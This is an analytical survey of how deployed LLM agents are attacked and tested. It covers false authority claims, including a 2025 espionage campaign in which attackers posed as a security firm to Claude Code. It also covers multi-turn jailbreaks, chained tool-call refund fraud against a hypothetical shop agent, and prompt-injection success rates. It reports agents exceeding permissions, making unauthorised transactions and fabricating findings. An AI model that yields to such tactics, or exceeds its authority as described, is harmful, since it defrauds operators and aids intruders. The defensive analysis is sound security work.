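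Strengthening a direction taken from the assistant could backfire. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studied a different direction, derived from the assistant's preferences between tasks. This direction also controlled the choices of other characters, and strengthening it appeared to make an evil character more evil on open-ended questions.

These repairs may also need redoing for each model. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a repair aimed at roleplay cut the share of attacks that succeeded on one model, Falcon-Mamba, from 81.5% to 17.5%, but failed on two others. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length before answering. The link between roles and position on the axis therefore has better support than any repair based on it. A shop that rents its model from another company usually couldn't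 apply such a repair, because it has no access to the model's activations.

A simpler idea is to remind the model in words who it is. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions with agents, inserted a short reminder and an example of the required output format. Compliance with four other strict formats rose by 8.1 percentage points, but a comparison text with the same structure and no mention of the model's identity worked just as well. The improvement on those formats therefore can't have come from restoring the model's persona.

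### Roles that the user claims

A user's false claim to be an auditor, a developer or an authorised tester can work without the model changing character. A shop's assistant is supposed to help the shop's managers, so it may still be fully in its usual character when it obeys someone posing as a manager. Lu and colleagues found that clear, limited tasks keep a model close to the assistant, and a request to process one refund is such a task. They didn't test false claims by users, but their results suggest that a floor on the assistant direction would do little against such claims.

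Competing objectives fit this case better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claimed purposes, such as research or education, among the attacks that set helpfulness against safety. When someone claims authority, however, the conflict may come from the operator's wishes as much as from training. The shop wants the agent to cooperate with managers and refuse strangers, and the agent has to decide which it is talking to.

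An agent can't reliably tell from the conversation whether someone's claimed role is real, because a false claim can use exactly the same words as a true one. Suppose that 1,000 people tell an agent they are authorised testers, and 950 of them are. If the other 50 write what an honest tester would write, the message leaves the odds that any given person is honest at 19 to 1. An agent that believes everyone will help the 50 impostors, and refusing everyone to prevent this would turn away the 950 real testers. Better training can help an agent catch careless liars, but not those whose messages match an honest tester's.

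An identity check helps only if it verifies the claim the user is making. A login can show that a user is a particular customer or works for a particular security firm, but not that the company whose network he wants to test has given permission.

An agent that believes someone posing as an auditor might hand over the accounts. Agents also sometimes exceed their permissions when nobody has lied to them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents tasks with stated limits and recorded which limits the over-helpful ones exceeded. Across the model families, they most often exceeded limits on data, then limits on the scope of the task. An attacker who claims authority is therefore asking an agent to do something many agents already tend to do.

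The security company Palo Alto Networks describes two tests in *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026). In one, its automated attacker told a finance agent that a real withdrawal was an internal test and claimed to switch on a developer mode. The agent withdrew $900 without asking for further authorisation. In the other, the attacker gave the agent a role from a film and disguised the request. The agent agreed to get around a limit on viewing past transactions, but the published exchange ends with it asking for the user's credentials, before it has looked anything up. Palo Alto sells this kind of testing and doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the $900 withdrawal shows that false claims can lead an agent to move money, but not how often. That attack also combined two false claims, and either one might have been enough.

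### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that attackers had used a false role against real targets. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and posed to it as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. They also split the attacks into smaller technical tasks, according to a passage of the report quoted in Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. Taken separately, many of those tasks probably looked like ordinary security work.

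The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into some of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimated that its model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at strategic points. Fortune (2025) reported that at the peak the model made thousands of requests, often several per second.

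Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with governments and other companies, and added new classifiers to detect similar abuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Monitoring therefore caught the campaign, but it did not prevent every break-in.

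Outside experts doubted parts of this account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some thought Anthropic had played down the human contribution and others suspected marketing. In Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the complete lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help other defenders recognise the same attackers. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, which also suggests that the operators could not leave it to work unsupervised.

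How independently the model worked matters less for the question of false roles, because Claude Code carried out parts of an attack for users who had lied about who they were, even if people did far more of the work than Anthropic estimated. But the evidence for the lie also comes from Anthropic. The operators both lied and split up the work, so the case can't show which tactic did more to get past the safeguards.

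Refusing every request for security testing would have stopped this approach, but it would also have turned away defenders, who use the same tools to find weaknesses in their own networks. A provider could instead ask for proof from outside the conversation, such as confirmation from the company that owns the network. That would slow down honest testers, so a provider would probably want to reserve it for the most dangerous tasks.

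### A false manager at the shop

The shop with the refund agent is in an easier position than Anthropic because it knows who its managers are. Suppose a customer who received headphones 50 days ago tells the agent that he is a regional manager checking whether refunds work, and asks it to send the $180 he paid to a new card. An honest manager might make the same request, but the policy forbids the refund both because the 30 days have passed and because the money would go to the wrong card.

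Safety training offers little protection because the request isn't dangerous in itself. The shop's instructions don't mention managers, so the model has to infer whether a manager may waive the rules. The shop could add that staff never make requests through the customer chat. This would help, but a reminder to check authorisation did not stop every forbidden call in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests.

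A safety classifier could flag every message in which someone claims to work for the shop. That would work badly for a service whose honest users often make such claims, but it would cause this shop little trouble if its staff have another way to reach the payment system. The customer might still avoid the filter by only hinting that he works there, or by building up to the claim over several messages.

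The payment software can stop the refund if it takes the customer's login, the delivery date and the original card from the shop's own records. But if the refund tool has the model fill in the name of the manager who approved an exception, an agent that accepts the story will enter the false manager's name. The software would treat the customer's lie as an approval.

The $180 refund wouldn't require human confirmation because it is below $200. For a larger refund, the approval screen would need to show that the request came from a customer account. Monitoring could flag the new card and the late date after the $180 had been paid, which would still be in time to stop a second attempt.

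Real managers need a way to check that refunds work. The shop can give them a staff login and a copy of the agent connected to a payment system that moves no money. It can then instruct the live agent to refuse test refunds to anyone who claims to be a manager, because real managers can run their tests on the copy.

These checks work only for facts the shop has on record. If a customer says an employee promised him an exception over the phone, neither the agent nor the payment software can tell whether that is true. For the agent to honour such promises safely, employees would have to log them where the payment software can check them.

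## Why long conversations succeed where single requests fail

Suppose the customer with the 50-day-old headphones asks for a refund to a new card, and the agent refuses. He keeps asking, adding a little more each time about his supposed job as a manager, and after the tenth message the agent issues the refund.

One explanation, the context explanation, is that the conversation changed how the model treated the request. The request came in the tenth message, after nine friendly exchanges, and some of the model's own answers may have assumed that the user had the job he claimed. A safety classifier that read only the last message would miss this context.

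The repetition explanation is that ten messages gave him ten chances. A model's answers vary at random, and he could reword his request after each refusal. If every message had a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten worked, even if he sent each one in a new conversation.

The shop's best response depends on which explanation is right. If attacks succeed because of the context that builds up, the classifier should read the whole conversation, and the agent could check each payment without the earlier messages. If they succeed because of repeated attempts, the shop should limit how often a customer can ask again after a refusal. It would also have to count attempts across conversations, because someone who opens ten new chats gets as many chances as someone who asks ten times in one.

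### Success rates since 2024

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described a multi-turn jailbreak called Crescendo in 2024. It starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden one, referring back to the model's own answers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Crescendo is highly effective even against leading defences. Also in 2024, Li and colleagues at Scale AI studied multi-turn attacks by people. *M2S* (2025) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while automated single-turn attacks had single-digit success rates against strong defences. This comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from using multiple turns, because the multi-turn attacks were also carried out by people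 and the single-turn attacks by programs.

Newer models resist multi-turn attacks better, but not reliably. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran an automated attack of up to five messages on 159 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 80.5% of them with Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, compared with 46.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 13.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Allowing five more messages in conversations where the attack had failed raised the rates for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna by 8.2 percentage points each. The study did not include the flagship models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

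In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), models playing the user argued with other models for five messages to get them to write essays against scientific or historical consensus. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote such an essay in 51% of conversations, and Grok 4.20 did in 11%.

### How context changes the model's response

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied how context affects a model's internal processing, using Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts this processing when the model begins to produce harmful text. Automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful goals succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original and 54.2% on the hardened version. In earlier tests by the developers of circuit breakers, single-turn attacks of kinds not used in the training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on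 average. The defence worked far better against single messages than against conversations, but some of the gap may come from repetition, because the attacking program could send up to ten messages and go back up to ten times to replace one that had failed.

The group took five successful conversations that they had conducted by hand, kept the final harmful answer the same word for word, and varied how much of the conversation the model read before it. They then ran a small classifier on the model's activations for each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. They had trained this classifier on harmful and harmless single exchanges, and it sorted new single exchanges with over 99% accuracy.

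The classifier tended to label fewer tokens harmful as the model read more of the conversation, and the sharpest drop usually came when the group added the second-to-last exchange. After the full, gradual conversation, the classifier labeled most of the answer harmless. When the group replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the classifier labeled considerably more of the same answer harmful. Their explanation is that no single message contains enough explicit harm to trigger a refusal, and by the last one the model has all the context it needs to answer.

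Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested which parts of the conversation mattered. When they pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, the readings were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked, so the effect comes from the text itself, whether or not it arrives in separate turns. Hiding the model's earlier answers raised the harmful share in some conversations but made little difference in others, so a model's tendency to build on what it has already written explains only part of the effect.

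This is detailed evidence for the context explanation, but it comes from five conversations, one kind of attack and a small model from 2024. The classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so, as the group acknowledges, it may have responded to some other difference between those and long conversations.

Models also get worse at ordinary tasks when instructions arrive gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split the instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or database queries, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models scored 90% on average with the full instructions and 65% with the pieces. Their best runs were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a lot. Models often guessed the missing details, offered a complete solution too early, and kept relying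 on it even after new information showed it was wrong.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than a lack of ability. Either account could apply to the refund agent. If it wrongly assumes in the third message that the customer is a manager, it may still be relying on that assumption in the tenth. However, these experiments didn't involve attacks, so they don't show that safeguards weaken in the same way. They may even lend some support to the repetition explanation, because an attacker gains more by repeating a conversation if its outcome can vary widely from one run to the next.

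### How much depends on the number of tries

Zhang, Wei and colleagues measured this directly in *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They ran five published multi-turn attacks on the 159 HarmBench requests, first with up to 50 messages to the model per request, and then with at most ten and no restarts. They also rescored the results so that an attack counted as successful only if three different graders agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-5, in percent:

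| Attack | 50 messages, own grader | 10 messages, own grader | 50 messages, three graders | 10 messages, three graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |

When three graders had to agree that an attack succeeded, the smaller budget cut ActorBreaker's success by more than half and X-Teaming's by a third. Both can abandon a failing approach and start another, so they benefit from extra tries. Repetition therefore explains a good deal of the success of some attacks. Crescendo, which keeps to one general approach, did almost as well with 10 messages as with 50. The choice of grader often mattered more than repetition or the message budget. Foot-in-the-Door looked about three times as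 effective as Crescendo under each attack's own grader, but less effective than Crescendo when all three graders had to agree.

A ten-message conversation gives an attacker up to ten tries, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare these conversations with ten separate single requests. The benchmark therefore does not show how much of the attacker's success comes from the conversation itself rather than from the extra tries.

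Repeating an attack can also make it more likely to succeed, even when the attack never changes. For *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced 10,389 scripted conversations with two to six user messages each and ran them repeatedly against five models. With GPT-4.1-mini, one grader counted 75% of the scripts as successful on the first run and 88% at least once in ten runs. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, the same grader put first-run success at 83%, while another put it at 27%. People who checked a sample of that model's answers agreed with the first grader 77% of the time and with the second only 13%. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but both graders recorded more successes with more runs.

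The scripts are also evidence that context helps the attacker. Each script is fixed in advance, so the attacker can't adapt during the conversation, and on the first run it gets only one try. Song and colleagues found that, on the first run, the scripts beat single-message attacks written for the same harmful goals, by a margin that grew with the number of messages. The comparison was uneven, though, because the group had selected scripts that already worked on a set of test models, so much of the trial and error took place before the measured runs. A different program wrote the single-message attacks, and it may have been a weaker attacker.

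### The same request after a different conversation

A more direct test keeps the last message the same and changes what comes before it. Wei, Lee and Erichson took attacks that had already succeeded, removed the attacker's earliest messages, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, and let the model write new replies. For five-message attacks, the shortest remaining sequence that worked about as well as the original contained about half the messages on average. More than half of the two-message attacks worked with the last message alone.

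In many attacks, the early messages were not needed as context. The attacker may still have needed them to find the later ones, as Wei, Lee and Erichson point out, since an attacker learns from each refusal what to try next. That fits the repetition explanation. But the other half of the messages usually had to stay, so context still seems to matter in longer attacks. Some of the short sequences may also have looked sufficient by chance, because a model can reply differently to the same messages.

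*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. The study used 60 questions that models sometimes refuse, each asking for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions. Nine models each received every question ten times in each of three conditions: with nothing before it, after a harmless question on the same topic, and after a larger version of the same request that was written to be refused. The question itself was worded identically in all three conditions.

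The harmless question made all nine models less likely to answer, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points. A larger request raised the share of answers from 29.3% to 65.8% for Claude Opus 5 but lowered it from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since each condition had the same number of runs, repetition can't explain these changes. They also rule out a simple version of the context explanation, in which any friendly exchange weakens the safeguard.

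It is uncertain how far this carries over to jailbreaks, because the test used opinion questions and conversations of only two messages. Jordan repeated it with requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, mostly for something usable such as instructions or code, and no model became significantly more likely to comply. This is somewhat reassuring for the shop, because a refund is closer to usable help than to an opinion.

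Refusing early may protect a model later in the conversation. Jordan cites an earlier multilingual study in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. The refusal itself may have caused the drop, or models may refuse some requests more firmly than others from the start.

### A fair comparison

To separate the explanations for jailbreaks, researchers would have to give two attackers the same harmful goals and the same number of messages, say ten per goal. One attacker would send all ten in a single conversation, while the other would start a new conversation for each message. Both could read every earlier reply and reword their next request, but the target model would have the earlier exchanges in its context only in the single conversation. The same program should write both sets of attacks, and the same grader should score them.

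If both attackers achieved about the same number of goals, repetition would be enough to explain why long conversations succeed. If the attacker using a single conversation achieved clearly more, that would show that context helps the attacker. That attacker could also achieve fewer, if early refusals made the target more cautious. Researchers should repeat the comparison with one, five, ten and fifty messages, because context might need several exchanges to have any effect, while repetition helps from the second try.

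A further test could put each successful conversation into a single message, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did. Laban and Hayashi designed a similar control for ordinary tasks, giving the model all the pieces of an instruction as one list. If the combined message worked just as well on current models, a classifier would have to recognise the harmful build-up whether it appeared in one message or across several, and counting turns would be of little use.

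A comparison of long conversations with single requests must count messages, not conversations. An attacker who holds ten conversations of ten messages each has had 100 chances, so comparing them with ten single requests would make context look much more powerful than it is. For the shop, the count should also reflect how many tries an attacker can realistically make. A customer can easily send ten messages, but if the shop blocks an account after five refusals, a success rate measured over 50 tries overstates the risk from that account.

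### What changes when the target has tools

Tools don't necessarily make a model easier to jailbreak through conversation. In *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026), giving Llama 3.1 8B tools lowered the success rates of two multi-turn attacks (from 91% to 78% and from 76% to 55.5%) but raised a third's from 51% to 56%. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that some attacks depend on. They used one small model and goals from HarmBench, so the result is weak evidence about whether a customer can persuade a shop's agent to make a payment.

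Tools change what the model reads and the harm that can follow. The model now also reads tool results. If the agent has a memory, it reads notes from earlier conversations too, so opening a new chat no longer gives it a clean history. An attacker can also reach a forbidden result through several tool calls that are each allowed.

Suppose a customer buys three speakers in one order for $180 each, and all of them work. The shop's agent keeps notes on each customer, and the software adds those notes to the model's input when the customer returns.

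1. On Monday, the customer reports that one speaker is dead. The agent finds that the order arrived nine days ago, refunds $180 to the original card, and saves a note that a speaker arrived faulty.
2. On Wednesday, he opens a new chat and reports the same fault in the second speaker. The model now reads Monday's note and a record of the completed refund, and the agent pays another $180.
3. On Friday, he reports the third speaker. Two notes and two refunds now make a bad batch look likely, and the agent pays again.

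Each refund on the order follows the shop's written policy and is below the $200 approval limit. Together they total $540, which no employee has approved, although the shop meant the limit to apply to the whole order. The customer never claimed a false role or asked for anything the policy forbids. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign split up their attacks in a similar way.

The notes make the fraud easier because they make a claim look like a fact. Monday's note should have said that the customer reported a fault. The payment record is accurate, but it shows only that the agent paid. The model may still take it as confirmation that the speaker was broken.

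The payment software can stop this chain if it adds up all refunds on an order before it applies the $200 limit. Wednesday's refund would bring the total to $360, so the request would go to an employee. A customer could still spread false claims over several orders, so the shop may want a limit per customer too.

Other chains combine different tools. If the agent can also send free replacements, a customer might get both a refund and a new speaker for the same complaint. The shop can forbid that combination once someone has thought of it, but ten tools allow 100 sequences of two calls and 1,000 of three, even before counting the different amounts, orders and addresses in each call. It is usually easier to state which results must never occur, such as two remedies for one item, and have the software check each new call against everything the agent has done.

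### Why the grader needs the whole record

If the shop's testers tried the speaker fraud, many graders would miss it. Someone who read only the last reply would see a polite message about a $180 refund. A program that compared each tool call with the written policy would pass all three. Even a careful reader of Friday's full conversation could miss the total without seeing the earlier payments. The grader needs all three conversations, the payment records, and the rule as the shop meant it. Hashemi Rad and colleagues' check of the final database state would work here, as long as the test starts before Monday's refund and ends after Friday's.

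Similarly, in chat tests, a grader that reads only the end of a conversation can record a success for the defence when the model failed earlier. Nogueira and colleagues had their grader examine every reply because models often wrote the forbidden essay at the second or third message, then softened or withdrew it by the fifth. Zhang and colleagues note that a model may also refuse the final request after giving away useful information.

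The whole record can also show that an agent did not fail. If an employee had approved the second and third refunds and logged the approval, the same $540 would be within the rules. A grader given only the payments would wrongly count a successful attack, and the shop might tighten a limit that had worked.

Giving the whole record to a grader that is itself a language model is risky. In the experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the model treated a harmful answer as less harmful when its input included the conversation leading up to that answer, and a grader might make the same mistake. The shop can reduce this risk by first having an ordinary program add up the refunds and look for approvals. The grader can then read the conversations to judge what the program can't, such as whether the agent revealed a stranger's address.

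## Whether tests before launch predict what happens after it

Suppose that before launch, the shop's testers try 300 times to get a forbidden refund and fail every time. Over the next year, customers may make thousands of attempts, some using attacks unknown when testing ended, and the shop may give the agent new tools. People who prioritize release testing can accept all this and still argue that most of these problems call for a better test before launch.

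### The number of tries

Take an attack that works with probability *p* on each try, and assume that the tries are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case at least one try succeeds, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once about 10% of the time with ten tries, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. A tester who requested each forbidden refund once would probably report that the agent refuses nearly all of them, even though a customer who requested one 100 times would have a better than even chance of getting it.

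The same formula shows what a clean test can rule out. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 of the shop's tries would fail only about 5% of the time, so the shop can reject rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 attempts by customers would produce ten false refunds on average. For any number of clean tries *n*, the limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean tries.

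Kaur's calculation shows how much a test with no successful attacks shifts the odds between two chosen success rates. The 3/*n* limit doesn't require choosing rates, but it is only an upper bound, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero up to it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, working as a browser agent, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers will do, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

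#### When tries are not independent

Imagine two agents that each give in to 1% of attacks on average. Every attack on agent A has a 1% chance of working each time it is tried. With agent B, one wording in 100 always works and the others never do. An attacker who repeats one wording 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against A, but a 1% chance against B. Trying 100 different wordings gives a 63% chance against either agent. But once the attacker finds a wording that works on B, they can use it as often as they like, and so can anyone they send it to.

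Published prompt injection results show that real tries are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat takes figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests and safeguards at release. The table compares these figures with CAISI's January 2025 results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its last column applies the formula to the single-try rate.

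| Test | One try | Repeated tries | Repeated tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38% after 10, 99% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |

Repetition helped the attacker in every test, but less than it would have if the tries had been independent, probably because some goals are much harder than others. For example, CAISI's averages would fit four goals that the attacker achieves on 71% of tries and a fifth that it never achieves. The formula for independent tries overstates the effect of repetition when goals differ like this. Even so, a single-try rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do, since the attack success rate against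 Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% on one try to 63% over 100 tries.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed on the next try. Clean results are also weaker evidence when the tries are not independent. If the shop's 300 tries are all variations on five ideas, the shop has learned a lot about those five but very little about any others.

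None of this proves that testing has to continue after launch. Developers can have an automated attacker make 30,000 tries beforehand, and they can report success rates for different numbers of tries, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do for some tests. The remaining problem is a failure so rare that no test of practical size is likely to find it, even though one of thousands of customers will eventually trigger it.

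### Old attacks and new ones

CAISI's January 2025 experiments also show how much a result depends on which attacks the testers use. CAISI ran AgentDojo, the benchmark from the CaMeL tests, on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks far better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model. They used a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop the attacks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings without being adapted to them.

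The choice of attack goals also mattered, because a benchmark cannot reveal failures on goals it leaves out, however many attacks it contains. CAISI added three goals that AgentDojo lacked: running a program from an untrusted web address, copying out a user's files in bulk, and sending personalised phishing e-mails. The agent frequently carried them out.

Someone who relied on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated an attacker willing to adapt. But supporters of release testing can fairly cite this experiment too, because Anthropic could have commissioned it before launch. Although CAISI published it about three months after the model came out, the work needed only access to the model and skilled people who were free to invent attacks.

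After testing ends, attackers can study the finished defence for as long as they like. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### The model and the system around it

Many release tests examine the model without the tools, instructions and filters it will have in the product customers use. The studies by Gupta and by Cartagena and Teixeira found that refusals in chat don't reliably carry over to tool calls. Anthropic saw something similar with its own model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. In pilot tests where it operated a graphical interface, the model wrote those instructions and kept accounts for a criminal gang, but it rarely or never did such things in text-only tests. Anthropic concluded that its usual safety training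 is probably less effective in graphical interfaces. Opus 4.5, which had already been released, gave similar results in the same setting.

The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the setting, so no single rate can describe Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.6 in every product that uses them. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model in a graphical interface. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content.

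Wicaksono and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to Cartagena and Teixeira's similarly titled study), looked for failures that appear only when a model runs as an agent. They compared attacks on the open model GPT-OSS-20B by itself and inside a system of several agents. Their software breaks an agent's run into separate actions and records the context each one received. Four user messages led to 29 actions, which together used every tool, agent and memory in the system. Checking only the replies to those four messages would have missed most of what the system did, and an attack that fails in the opening message might still work at a later action.

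Testing a model without its product's default instructions can also make the product look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions gave the agent chances to make mistakes even without an outside attacker. Without further instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 6.8%. OpenAI then added the policy its users get by default, which tells the model when to ask for approval. The rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%, and most of the difference between the two models disappeared.

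Instructions also affect how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled them better on claude.ai, where it had safety instructions, than through the API (which developers use to build their own products) without those instructions. A shop that builds a refund agent through the API therefore can't assume that results from the website apply to its agent.

One solution is to test the whole system before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic can do that for their own products, but they can't test every combination of tools and rules that their customers will build. The shop would have to test its own agent, ideally on a copy like the one its managers use for test refunds. It knows which refunds are forbidden, so it can do this part of the job better than the model's developer, but it may not have anyone who is good at attacking language models.

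### A few testers and many attackers

Tests before release usually have deadlines. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and used them to study how well it could do AI research. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by models, tested GPT-6 Astra for three days. Fable 5 was suspended soon after launch even though testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards.

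Public competitions can bring in far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one on Gray Swan's online platform, where security researchers competed for prize money by trying to get models to write malicious code, spread misinformation or produce violent or unlawful content, among other goals. Some attacks used images. In one example, a user persuaded an assistant over several messages to look up another patient's medical records and disclose them. The study calls this a prompt injection, but it is also a multi-turn jailbreak in the broad sense because the attacker was the user. It closely resembles a customer asking the refund agent for a stranger's address. The organisers add successful attacks to public benchmarks and leaderboards as they come in, so later models face attacks that the earliest ones did not.

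A later competition tested only indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants against 13 leading models. The models worked as coding agents, computer-use agents and agents with other tools. At least one attempt succeeded against every model.

That works out at about 19,000 attempts per model. If the attempts were independent, they would have about an 85% chance of finding a weakness that works once in 10,000 tries, compared with 3% for the shop's 300. Competitions are therefore good at finding rare failures, but this also makes one success against each model weak evidence of how easy the models are to attack. The differences between models are more informative. CAISI found that attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and that more capable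 models were not consistently more robust. A shop that upgrades to a more capable model can't assume that the new one will be harder to attack.

After the competition, the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold. Some groups of attacks worked across many models and tasks, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat a strong model are therefore a useful release test for a weaker one, but a test built from attacks on a weaker model is much easier to pass.

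A developer could hold such a competition before launch. It might be worth the money for an ordinary shop assistant. It is less attractive for a model that might help with cyberattacks, because hundreds of strangers would get access to the model before the developer knew whether its safeguards worked. Vetting the participants could reduce this risk, but the developer would then have fewer of them.

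### Changes after launch

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By 29 September it had put the model into a kind of product that the original card did not cover, agents called "dots" that run all the time, and had added an appendix on them. OpenAI also notes in the card that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch, so a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

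Safeguards change too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and could improve on child safety. It addressed most of these problems by changing claude.ai's system instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an adjustment after which the safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Such an adjustment could also let more attacks through, and the old test results can't show whether it does.

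Other changes besides gift cards would also make the shop's 300 clean tries out of date. If the shop gives the agent a memory, a customer can attempt the speaker fraud. If it adds an instruction that managers may approve exceptions, someone posing as a manager can ask for one. Even if the shop changes nothing, its supplier may replace the model.

Supporters of release testing can reply that each of these changes is a new launch and needs its own test. A shop would start by rerunning its old attacks to see whether earlier failures have returned, which engineers call regression testing. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from previous testing periods for Astra and also ran new rounds of automated red teaming. The shop also needs new attacks, because its old ones don't cover gift cards.

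If a company changes its agent every month and retests after every change, its release testing closely resembles continuous testing. The two still differ when the agent stays the same and the attackers improve. For example, a policy of testing at each release would not require the company to test again when someone posts a new jailbreak on a forum.

Release tests also depend on what companies learn from deployed systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions new tests modelled on real incidents, and OpenAI built some of its Astra tests from difficult conversations between users and earlier models. Without records of how earlier systems failed in use, both companies would have had to guess more about what to test.

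### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model handled multi-turn conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about tracking and surveillance or influence operations worse. Its resistance to prompt injection was similar or better on every test in the card, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

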